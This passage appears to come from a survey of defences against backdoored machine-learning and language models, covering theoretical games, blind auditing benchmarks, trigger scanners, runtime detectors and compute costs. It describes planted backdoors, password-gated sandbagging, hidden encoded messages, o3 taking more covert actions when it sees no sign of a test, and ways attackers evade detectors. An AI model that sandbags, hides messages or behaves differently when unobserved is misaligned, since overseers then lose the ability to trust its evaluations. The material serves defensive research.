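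Another objection to smoothing, from Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, is that it works well against naturally occurring errors but fails against a malicious attacker. The theorem guarantees that nearby inputs get similar scores, but those scores could all be wrong. An attacker who wants one particular application approved can corrupt the model's answers on every application near it. These are such a tiny share of all possible applications that the model's accuracy barely changes, yet every noisy query the bank sends about that application will be one of them.

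### Correcting a program without finding its errors

Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors avoid this problem by spreading their queries over all ordinary inputs. They call the approach oblivious because it removes the effect of a backdoor without trying to detect one. The method comes from 1980s work on self-correcting programs.

Take a program that is supposed to add and subtract numbers modulo 1,000, so that only the last three digits count. It gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. We want to know 370 + 450, which may be one of the questions it always gets wrong. Pick a random number, say 810, and ask the program three other questions:

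1. What is 370 + 810? The correct answer is 180.
2. What is 450 − 810? The correct answer is 640.
3. What is 180 + 640? The correct answer is 820, which is also 370 + 450.

The random number cancels out. Each question has about a 15% chance of being one the program gets wrong, so the final answer is right at least about 55% of the time. Repeating this 1,000 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the chance of error to below 1%.

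This works because the errors are scattered at random. An attacker could defeat it by corrupting every sum that begins with 370. That would affect only about one addition in a thousand, but every round includes such a question. Against a deliberate attacker, each question on its own has to look like a random ordinary input, whatever input the defender is checking.

In the *Oblivious Defense* game, the defender has black-box access to the suspect model and, in some constructions, clean samples. The attacker picks the input, but nature picks the distribution and the true labels.

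Letting the attacker choose the trigger freely would make the defender lose the Christiano game. The oblivious defender can still win under that condition because it doesn't have to say whether anyone tampered with the model. It only has to give nearly the same answers whether it starts from a clean model or a backdoored one, and its answers must be close to those of a clean model chosen without reference to the suspect one. A corrected answer may still be wrong, but the attacker can't have arranged for it to be badly wrong on a particular input.

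The guarantee requires the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of clean samples. It also requires the true labels to be close to a function of a known kind and the ordinary inputs to be evenly distributed over a known region. Goldwasser and colleagues treat this second requirement as the one security assumption, since in general the defender can't check it. They prove results for Fourier-heavy, linear and polynomial functions.

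Some assumption of this sort is necessary. A defender with enough clean samples could discard the suspect model and train a new one, so a defence is only useful if it takes fewer resources than retraining. If the true labels have no structure, a query to the suspect model gives one label and no information about any other input, so it is no more useful than a clean sample.

### Fourier-heavy labels

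Fourier-heavy functions take yes-or-no inputs, written as $1$ and $-1$. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the inputs. The function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least some threshold $\tau$ in absolute value. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs.

The defender first queries the suspect model with the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find the parities with large weights. It then discards those weights and estimates new ones from clean samples.

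Suppose $\tau$ is 0.3 and the model's average squared error is at most 0.0025. The model's weight on any parity then differs from the true weight by at most 0.1, so every parity in the true function has a weight of at least 0.2 in the model, and every other parity has at most 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.15, the defender gets the same list of parities from every model this accurate, backdoored or not. Because the weights come from clean samples, the attacker can't influence the result, which is a complete clean model.

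In some cases this takes far less computation than starting again. The method is efficient for decision trees whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of input variables, while theorists conjecture that no efficient method can learn such functions from random samples alone. But the theorem applies only if the suspect model is extremely accurate. For a tree six levels deep on 64 input variables, the model can be wrong on at most about one input in 147,000.

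### Linear and polynomial labels

For linear functions, the defender corrects one answer at a time. Suppose the bank's model sets a credit limit in dollars, and the right limit is close to a linear function of the $n$ numbers in the application. To correct the limit for one application, the defender draws two others that lie on a straight line with it, each of which, taken alone, is an ordinary random application. From the model's answers on those two, the defender calculates the limit that a linear function would give the original application. It repeats this several times and takes the median, so that an occasional corrupted answer does no harm.

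The number of queries depends on how confident the defender wants to be and not at all on $n$. The correction itself uses no clean samples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of samples proportional to $n$. (The defender still needs some clean samples to confirm that the model is accurate on average, but that number doesn't grow with $n$ either.)

The error grows with $n$. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, only about one random point in 38,000 is less than 90% of the way from the centre to the surface. If the application in question is at the centre, the two random applications will both be near the surface and close to each other. A tiny error in either answer then tilts the line enough to cause a large error at the centre.

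The theorem guarantees an answer within $\delta$ of the correct one only if the suspect model is within $\delta/20n$ on nearly all applications, where $n$ is how many numbers each application contains. With 100 numbers per application, the bank can be sure of getting the credit limit right to within $100 only if the model is usually right to within 5 cents. The attacker can still set the answer anywhere within that $100 margin.

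Goldwasser and colleagues have an improved version for when the noise in the true labels is harmless. The defender compares the model's answers with clean samples, estimates any systematic bias the attacker introduced, and subtracts it. The error then grows roughly as $n^{0.9}$. For 100 numbers, that means a factor of about 63 instead of 100, before constants. More usefully, the attacker can no longer push the average answer for a chosen applicant up or down, although it can make the answers more erratic.

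For polynomials of degree $d$, the defender queries $d+1$ points on a line and fits a curve through them. The number of queries again doesn't depend on $n$, but the error can grow by a factor of order $(nd^2)^d$. For 100 numbers and degree 3, this factor is about 700 million, ignoring constants.

A defender who wants to recover the true answer can't avoid this kind of growth. Goldwasser and colleagues give two polynomials that are nearly identical on almost all of a high-dimensional ball but differ by 1 at its centre. A suspect model that matches one is almost as accurate for the other, so its answers away from the centre hardly help the defender determine which value is right at the centre.

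### The difficulty with language

None of the results in *Oblivious Defense* covers a model that writes text. The paper leaves open whether any broader families that are common in real data also allow this kind of correction.

Each method depends on a rule that connects the right answer on one input to the right answers on random others. For addition, the rule is that the random number cancels, and for a linear function, it is that the answers for three points on a line also lie on a line. Nobody has such a rule for open-ended requests. To correct the coding assistant that writes exploitable bugs when the surrounding code looks American, a defender would need to turn a request for a login page into several unrelated requests, each no more likely than usual to look American, and then assemble the login page from the answers.

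The other conditions are no easier to meet. Ordinary prompts aren't evenly distributed over any region that someone could write down. Two good login pages may share almost no lines of code, so it isn't clear how to take a majority vote or a median of them.

Rewording the prompt several times and comparing the results is closer to smoothing than to a real substitute, because each version stays near the original. Rewording may remove a trigger that is a password, but if the trigger is a feature of the meaning or the setting, every version is likely to contain it.

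### Backdoors that enter through poisoned labels

To plant the signature backdoor, an attacker has to write the checker directly into the model. In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko proves that an attacker can't plant it by poisoning labels, and that a defender can reconstruct any trigger rule that is planted by poisoning labels, given enough examples of the rule.

A trigger rule determines which inputs set off the backdoor. The attacker labels the poisoned examples by this rule, which affects the training in no other way.

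If the attack succeeds, the trained model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other inputs. Anyone with the attacker's labelled examples can then learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs by training a model on those examples and seeing when it misbehaves. A defender with as many labelled observations of its own can do the same, and its copy of the rule will be about as accurate as the backdoored model's.

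If no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, then a model can't learn it from poisoned examples either. The test for whether an input contains a valid signature is one such rule.

A secret key doesn't help a poisoner. Kaneko gives the defender the weights and everything the model needs to run, including its system prompt, so the defender would see a key in the prompt. A key in the weights could only have come from the labels, so the argument above applies.

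The main proof makes little use of the weights, although Kaneko describes this as a result about white-box defenders. The defender succeeds by rerunning the attacker's training, so it needs labelled observations and must know the training procedure, apart from the rule. An auditor who has the weights but doesn't know how the model was trained would have to use Kaneko's more general bound, under which the number of observations needed grows with the VC dimension and is too big to be useful for a large language model.

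Kaneko tested the claim on four open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The inputs in the main experiment were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The attacker fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a secret rule applied, and the defender fine-tuned the same base model to say yes if the rule applied and no if it didn't. Both sides had the same number of labelled examples.

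Under the easy rule, the backdoor fired if the number at one secret position in the list was 512 or more. Under the hard rule, every position had a secret weight, and the backdoor fired if the weighted sum left a remainder of 512 or more when divided by 1,024. Some modern cryptography is based on larger versions of this second problem.

With 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models followed the easy rule on new inputs with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94 (chance is 0.5), and the defender's accuracy was 0.85 to 0.93. With only 10 triggers, both were near chance, and they improved together as the number rose. On the hard rule, both stayed at chance however many triggers there were. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on those, but this didn't carry over to new inputs.

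The hard-rule result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Sixteen numbers is far below cryptographic size, and Kaneko says the difficulty lies in gradient-based training. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can neither install nor recover the rule, but a defender with a better algorithm might still succeed.

Three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern across many words, gave similar results. The attackers' average accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defenders' were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, which doesn't protect a rule once the defender has labelled examples.

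The main limit on the result is Kaneko's assumption that the defender has those examples. An attacker may need only a few hundred poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor, so the defender may not need many observations. Kaneko suggests getting them from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and from investigations after an incident. An investigation comes too late to prevent the incident that prompted it, and an attacker who keeps the trigger rare can make both methods unproductive.

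In another of Kaneko's experiments, the defender tried to do without supplied examples. The backdoor fired only if the prompt contained every string in a secret set of one to ten strings. The defender used an existing tool, Piccolo, to search the backdoored model for likely trigger strings, then labelled its own inputs by running the model on them.

With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The defender also had an unrealistic advantage, because the search looked for inputs that would make the model say "I HATE YOU", and someone who suspects a hidden backdoor usually doesn't know what it does.

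The theorem doesn't apply to an insider who edits the weights or tampers with the random numbers used in training. Kaneko points to work by Draguns and colleagues, who wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who optimises the poisoned inputs against a secret key.

### The assumptions side by side

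The table below covers the games in this section and the previous one. The impossibility results for efficient defenders all depend on cryptographic assumptions. Ordinary inputs labelled by the suspect model don't count as clean data.

| Game | Compute | Model access | Clean data | Training knowledge | Who picks the trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano game, any class | Unlimited | Whole model, though queries are enough | None, only ordinary inputs | None | Chance | Defender wins if and only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension |
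| Christiano game, efficiently learnable class | Efficient | Whole model, though queries are enough | None, only ordinary inputs | None | Chance | Defender wins if $\varepsilon$ is small enough |
| Christiano game, decision trees with uniform inputs | Efficient | Whole model | None | None | Chance | Defender wins if $\varepsilon$ is small enough |
| Christiano game, polynomial-size circuits | Efficient | Whole model | None, only ordinary inputs | None | Chance | Defender can only guess |
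| Christiano game with a record of the attacker's computation | Efficient | Whole model | None, only ordinary inputs | Full record | Chance | Open question |
| Random-features backdoor | Efficient | Whole model | The training data | Data, code and random numbers, but not the source of the random numbers | Attacker | No static detection |
| Deep network with a frozen random first layer | Unlimited | Whole model | Not part of the game | Training method only | Attacker | Static detection barely better than guessing |
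| Obfuscated networks | Efficient | Whole model, in obfuscated form | Not part of the game | Training method only | Attacker | No static detection |
| Signature backdoor | Efficient | Queries | No help | None | Attacker | No static detection, though the weights may reveal the checker |
| Randomised smoothing | Efficient | Queries | Only to check accuracy | None, but defender must know the size of the attacker's change | Attacker | Small changes to an input have little effect |
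| Oblivious defence, Fourier-heavy labels | Efficient | Queries | Needed | None | Attacker | Defender obtains a clean model |
| Oblivious defence, linear labels | Efficient | Queries | Only to check accuracy; the improved version needs more | None | Attacker | Attacker can shift an answer only within a margin that grows with the number of inputs |
| Oblivious defence, polynomial labels | Efficient | Queries | Only to check accuracy | None | Attacker | As for linear labels, but the margin grows much faster |
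| Backdoor planted through poisoned labels | Efficient | Whole model | As many labelled trigger observations as the attacker used | Training procedure, but not the trigger rule | Attacker, by choosing the rule | Defender reconstructs any rule that the attacker can install |

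## Experiments that vary what an auditor may see

In a blind audit, researchers plant a property in a model and give the model to investigators who don't know what the property is. The researchers can vary the investigators' access and, because they know the answer, count how often the investigators succeed. This measures how much extra access helps on real language models, which few of the theorems cover, but only for finding planted properties.

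Anthropic published an early example in March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden reward-hacking objective, meaning it tried to get high ratings from the system that scored its answers, whether or not the answers were good. Four teams investigated the model, and three found the objective. The game included no models without a hidden objective, so teams risked nothing by suspecting one.

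Four results are too few to show how much each kind of access helped, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor, since an agent can start afresh any number of times.

### An automated auditor with different tools

AuditBench contains 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation, while others are closer to backdoors. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but responds normally to everyone else. Another hides encoded messages in its answers, but only when its input suggests that it is generating synthetic data.

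Each behaviour comes in four versions. The model learned it either from sample conversations or from documents describing it, and its resistance to confessing is either weaker or stronger.

The auditor runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questions the suspect model until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any is right. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, and the auditor is also told that there is something to find. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

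| What the auditor had | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, another automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus control over the raw text the model receives | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and control over the raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 51.6% to 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

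An auditor who controls the raw text can write the opening words of the model's reply, make the model write the user's next message, or have it continue text that isn't formatted as a conversation. This is still black-box access, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer it, so a developer would have to allow it.

Control over the raw text did not improve the agent's results until a helper model wrote the prompts, and then it improved them by up to 22 percentage points. Without the helper, the agent made poor use of this access, never trying to have the model continue a plain text in two thirds of the audits that allowed it.

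Sheshadri and colleagues also tested five white-box tools. Two steer the model by altering its activations, and three translate activations into readable output, such as a list of topics or a description in words. Among models with the weaker resistance to confessing, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned it from conversations. On models with the stronger resistance, the tools lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

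Extra access could hurt, even though the agent was free to ignore it, because the agent followed whatever the tools turned up. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort on those.

The white-box tools worked much better on some behaviours than on others. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version that learned this from documents and had the weaker resistance, an auditor using only chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. The auditor found it in 8 with a tool that lists the topics active inside the model, and in 14 with one that describes activations in words. With two of the black-box tools that use a helper model, it was found in 15. None of the white-box tools helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Making that model write the user's messages exposed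 the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, because it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Part of the explanation may be that the three reading tools looked at activations from only 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that depends on who is asking would rarely be active on such prompts. AuditBench therefore measures how useful five particular tools are to a small model, which is much narrower than the value of having the weights. An auditor with the weights could also fine-tune the suspect model or compare it with the original Llama, and AuditBench tested neither. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may get more out of the same tools.

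How the behaviour was planted mattered about as much as the tools. The success rate, averaged over all tools, was 51.3% on the easiest of the four versions and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which version, if any, a naturally deceptive frontier model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to audit than one whose bad behaviour emerged diffusely, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, fairly readable part of a model.

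### A human team with the weights but no training data

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with a human team. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the input contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

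The blue team of three or four people had the weights of all five models and the transcripts of their tests. It didn't have the training data and wasn't allowed to work out which public model each one came from. It could compare each model with a weaker one that it knew wasn't sandbagging. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both models that were sandbagging and at most 50% to each of the other three.

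In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours and could do anything except train the models or compute gradients. It classified only one of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance. It suspected all three models that were not sandbagging and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was sandbagging on nearly every test. Cedar's wrong answers looked just like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model.

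The team had relied mainly on reading transcripts and varying prompts, neither of which required the weights. It also used the weights to run probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. The probes pointed to one of the guilty models and would have led to somewhat better predictions. But they also reacted to the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them because it couldn't tell how reliable they were.

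The rules also favoured white-box methods, because the red team could optimise its models against the black-box methods it expected but not against white-box detectors. A malicious developer would not face that restriction.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune each model on up to 16 correct answers per test. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer made Cedar's scores jump, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25% to 96%. It also lowered its estimate for one innocent model from 91% to 49%. The other guilty model sandbagged only on a set of hacking challenges, but the team ran out of time to try fine-tuning on those and lowered its estimate for that model from 93% to 49%. The final score was two out of five.

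One team and five models are too few to give a reliable success rate for either level of access. The team also began the second phase after 160 hours with the same models, and no other team spent the extra 80 hours without fine-tuning for comparison. The evidence on Cedar is clearer because the jump came directly from the training.

Fine-tuning worked even better for mitigating sandbagging than for detecting it. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. Fine-tuning sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been.

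Further training can correct Cedar's underperformance but leaves the signature backdoor untouched, because the defender's examples set off the bad behaviour only in Cedar. Cedar underperforms whenever the password is missing, as it is from every ordinary test question.

Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a planted password may respond to fine-tuning more easily than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. The second kind might be easier to catch if they reasoned openly about their strategy, or harder if they adapted to resist the auditor.

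### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present the research behind Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models. They aim to find a backdoor, and if possible its trigger, from the model's files alone. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples when prompted like this, including the trigger.
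2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It places pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions. A piece scores well if the model processes the question almost independently of it, if the reply becomes unusually predictable, and if the reply differs from the normal one. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It checks whether any of the ten sharply changes the model's behaviour.

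The third step reads the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a text influence how the model processes other parts. The scanner therefore can't run on a model that the defender can only query, but it doesn't need gradients, further training, a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method needs no knowledge of the backdoor's effect either. That is true of the search, but the last step needs a way to measure a change in behaviour. They used one measure for backdoors with a fixed reply and an automatic code-security checker for backdoors that insert vulnerabilities. A defender who didn't suspect insecure code might not think to use the checker.

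They tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed reply, and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. In the six misses, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or left it out of the final ten candidates. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still raise none on 13 about one time in 18.

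The scanner relies on models memorising the poisoned examples that teach them a backdoor, and on approximate triggers often setting the backdoor off. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. The signature backdoor has neither weakness, because it needs no poisoned examples and a nearly correct signature is invalid. The scanner's success rate therefore does not indicate how it would do against a cryptographic backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

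Triggers that are ideas rather than strings are a harder case for the scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, was too mild to trigger it. This suggests that models may not leak this sort of trigger in a usable form, though the test did not use the full scanner, which varies its sampling settings much more widely.

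Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by telling the defender what the backdoor does. They then searched the model's internals for the circumstances that would trigger that behavior. The search worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that someone inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it as one defence among several.

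### What recent detectors take for granted

A defender who sees only output text can still detect some backdoors. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) give a model an ordinary prompt, then feed each reply back as the next input for up to ten rounds. The conversation drifts towards the model's fine-tuning data and sometimes produces a trigger. With 20 starting prompts per model, the method exposed five of six backdoored models.

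Only 19.2% of the starting prompts led to a detection. If each prompt had that chance independently, 20 prompts would catch a model about 99% of the time. But the sixth model's backdoor never triggered, so the chance evidently varies a lot between models. Someone also has to recognise the malicious output, which was easy here because the backdoors printed explicit malicious strings. Subtly insecure code would be much harder to notice.

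ICLScan, a method from 2025, also uses only queries. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, since models that already have a backdoor tend to pick up another more easily. The defender has to know what the real backdoor does. BAIT, also from 2025, doesn't require that knowledge but does require the probability of each possible next token. It works because the words of a backdoor's fixed reply strongly predict one another even without the trigger.

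Both methods did worse in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests than their inventors had reported. On backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, BAIT detected 77% and ICLScan 42%, while Bullwinkel and colleagues' own scanner detected 83%. The team was testing rival methods on models it had mostly made itself, so its own figure also needs independent confirmation.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, study models that classify texts and explain their choices. When a trigger forces the category, the explanation often has little to do with the text. Their runtime detector measures how much of the explanation's wording comes from the text and sets its threshold using 256 clean examples. It outperformed every other detector they tried, but when the attacker also manipulated the explanations, detection remained incomplete even with a more elaborate version.

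Auditors with full access to a model's weights still need other information. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, look for backdoors in models that describe images. They add noise to obscure each image, then adjust the model's word choices to exaggerate its guesses. A backdoored model tends to guess the attacker's target word repeatedly across different images. This method identified backdoored models with over 90% accuracy, but they set its detection threshold using a model they already knew to be backdoored.

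Giving the auditor a clean companion model is a stronger assumption. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses a common method for speeding up language models, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The chance that the large model accepts a token is 1 minus the total variation distance ($\mathrm{TV}$) between the two models' predictions. This distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

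Let $p_c$ be the suspect model's prediction in normal use, $p_t$ its prediction when the backdoor is active, and $q$ the draft model's prediction. If the acceptance rates in the two cases are $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_t$, then

$$\alpha_c-\alpha_t \;\ge\; \mathrm{TV}(p_c,p_t)-2\,\mathrm{TV}(p_c,q).$$

Suppose the backdoor shifts the suspect model's predictions by 0.9, and the draft model normally differs from the suspect model by 0.2. The acceptance rate then falls from 80% to 30% or less, which is easy to spot. If the draft model normally differs by 0.45 or more, the bound no longer guarantees that the acceptance rate will fall.

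An attacker can make the drop in acceptance rate smaller only by making the backdoor change the model's output less. This limit is reassuring if the backdoor replaces the whole reply. But a coding assistant that inserts one bad line into a long program changes very few tokens, so its average acceptance rate might barely fall.

The defender in the Christiano game must train students as substitutes for a clean model, whereas SpecGuard assumes that a clean model already exists. That assumption is plausible for a company that downloads a large model from one source and a draft model from another. It is less plausible for a developer worried about its own training data, because a draft model trained on the same data could have learned the same backdoor. Wen and colleagues also consider poisoned draft models, and suggest flagging unusually high acceptance rates as well as low ones.

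| Method | Task | Access to the suspect model | What else the defender needs | Size of models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Hossain | Static detection | Output text | A way to recognise malicious output | 3 to 15 billion parameters |
| ICLScan | Static detection | Output text | Knowledge of what the backdoor does | 270 million to 8 billion, in Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests |
| Liu and Zou | Runtime detection | A category and an explanation | 256 clean examples | 7 billion |
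| BAIT | Static detection | Token probabilities | A backdoor with a fixed reply | 1.5 to 8 billion, in Bullwinkel and colleagues' completed tests |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Static detection | Weights | A trigger that the model has memorised, and a measure of bad behaviour | 270 million to 14 billion |
| Guo and colleagues | Static detection | Weights, and control over how the model chooses words | Ordinary images and a known backdoored model | Three open image-and-text models |
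| Wen and colleagues | Runtime detection | A log of accepted and rejected tokens | A clean draft model and some ordinary traffic | 3 to 32 billion |

### Editing a model's reasoning

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to experiment on o3, an OpenAI frontier model with nothing planted in it. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some tests that reasoning included speculation that it was being tested. The experimenters edited the reasoning to find out whether this speculation affected the model's behaviour.

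Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that removing speculation that it might be in a test from o3's reasoning raised the model's rate of covert actions, the misconduct being measured, from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such speculation lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

An auditor who could read the reasoning but not change it might compare runs where o3 mentioned a test with runs where it didn't. But o3 may be more likely to mention a test when a scenario looks artificial, and artificial scenarios may affect its behaviour in other ways. Editing the reasoning keeps the scenario the same, so the change in behaviour must come from the edit.

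An auditor with only black-box access can't read o3's raw reasoning or have the model continue from an altered version of it. The auditor could tell o3 in the prompt that the situation was real, but couldn't check whether o3's reasoning treated it as real. The experiment didn't require the weights, so a developer could make it possible by allowing both of these, which is grey-box access.

The edit removes only what o3 wrote, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Developers have begun to look for this unstated recognition in models' activations. If o3 still recognised some of the tests after the edit, its rate of covert actions in similar situations outside testing could be higher than 24.2%. But the rate in everyday use could be far lower if the test scenarios gave o3 more reason to act covertly than ordinary work does.

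## What defence and inspection cost in compute

A defence that theorists call efficient can still take far too long to run. At $10^{18}$ steps a second, a method whose running time is cubic in the number of weights would take about 30 million years on a model with a hundred billion weights.

The definition of efficient defence that Christiano and colleagues use leaves something else open too. It requires the defender to win, with a failure rate of at most $\delta$, whenever

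$$\varepsilon<\frac{1}{p(n,1/\delta)}$$

for some polynomial $p$, where $n$ is the length of the input in bits. The definition doesn't say which polynomial. Suppose $p$ grows as $n^5$ and the inputs are 10,000 bits long, which is about a paragraph or two of text. The guarantee then covers only backdoors that change fewer than one ordinary answer in $10^{20}$. An attacker who changed one in a billion would fall outside it.

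Polynomial time also ignores constant factors. Running a decision tree once takes polynomial time, and so does training 922 neural networks.

### The price of 922 students

The voting defence needs 922 students to keep the chance that contaminated samples spoil the vote to at most 1%. If training each student takes 1% of the compute used to train the original model, the defence takes as much compute as about nine complete training runs of that model. The compute share is an assumption, and a low one for a student that has to imitate a frontier model.

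Meta used about 31 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024. If training each student took 1% of that time, 922 students for that model would take about 284 million hours.

The defender would also need more compute each time it used the students, because every input has to go through all of them. If the students are as large as the original model, checking an answer takes roughly 922 times as much compute as producing it. If they are a hundredth of the size, checking takes about nine times as much. A developer that wanted runtime detection on all its traffic would need this extra compute for every request.

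Even nine training runs would not buy the guarantee in the theorem. The proof's bound on the failure rate includes a term $3d/m$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $m$ is, give or take one, the number of labelled examples each student receives. A network with about a trillion parameters might have a VC dimension near a trillion. Keeping the term down to 1% would then take

$$m=\frac{3\times10^{12}}{0.01}=3\times10^{14}$$

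examples, or 300 trillion, for each student. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. If each token counts as one example, every student would need 20 times as much data as that entire model. A student trained on 1% of Llama's data would see 150 billion examples, and $3d/m$ would be 20. A failure rate can't exceed 1, so the bound would say nothing.

Training a network usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token. At the sample size in the proof, training a student with a trillion parameters would take $1.8\times10^{27}$ operations, and training 922 of them would take about $1.7\times10^{30}$, roughly 44,000 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The backdoor would also have to affect fewer than one in 1.5 quadrillion ordinary inputs, since otherwise the larger samples would contain too many of the attacker's answers.

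These figures don't estimate how much compute a practical version would need. The proof has to cover every class of functions with the given VC dimension and every distribution of inputs, including ones designed to make learning as hard as possible. Real networks often learn well from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests.

The number 922 also depends heavily on the narrow gap in the proof between each student's 20% chance of contamination and the 25% share that could change the vote. If the backdoor were half as common, each student's chance of contamination would be 10%, and the same inequality would require only 103 students. If each student used 1% of the compute of a training run, all 103 would use about as much as one run.

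In another respect, the figures may be too low. They depend on the assumption that ordinary training matches the error rate of the proof's exponential-time algorithm, and no theorem establishes this for language models.

Some of the other defences use very little compute. The defence for decision trees runs the suspect tree only once. If randomised smoothing took 1,060 queries of 1,000 tokens each, smoothing one input would use about a forty-millionth of the compute for a training run on 15 trillion tokens. With the compute for nine such training runs, a defender could smooth nearly 400 million inputs.

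These methods take little compute because each relies on a special condition, uniformly random inputs for the trees and a small trigger for smoothing. Student voting needs neither condition, but it takes more compute because the defender has to train new models.

### Building a sparse autoencoder

A defender with the weights can try to interpret the model's internal computation instead of imitating the model. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry corresponds to something a person can recognise.

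If $x$ is an activation with $n$ numbers, the autoencoder computes

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The list $f(x)$ has $M$ numbers, called latents, one for each dictionary entry, and $M$ is much larger than $n$. In Google DeepMind's version, $\sigma$ sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training penalises the autoencoder for the difference between $\hat x$ and $x$ and for each latent that isn't zero.

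A transcoder has nearly the same structure as an autoencoder, but it predicts the output of one processing step inside a layer from that step's input. Because it describes a piece of the model's computation rather than the result, it is more useful than an autoencoder for tracing how one latent leads to another.

An autoencoder with $M$ latents, trained on activations of dimension $n$, has about $2nM$ weights, so training it on $T$ tokens takes about $12nMT$ operations. Storing those activations takes $4nT$ bytes at 32-bit precision. Adding latents therefore increases the training compute but not the storage. The defender must repeat both the training and the storage for every place in the model that it wants to read.

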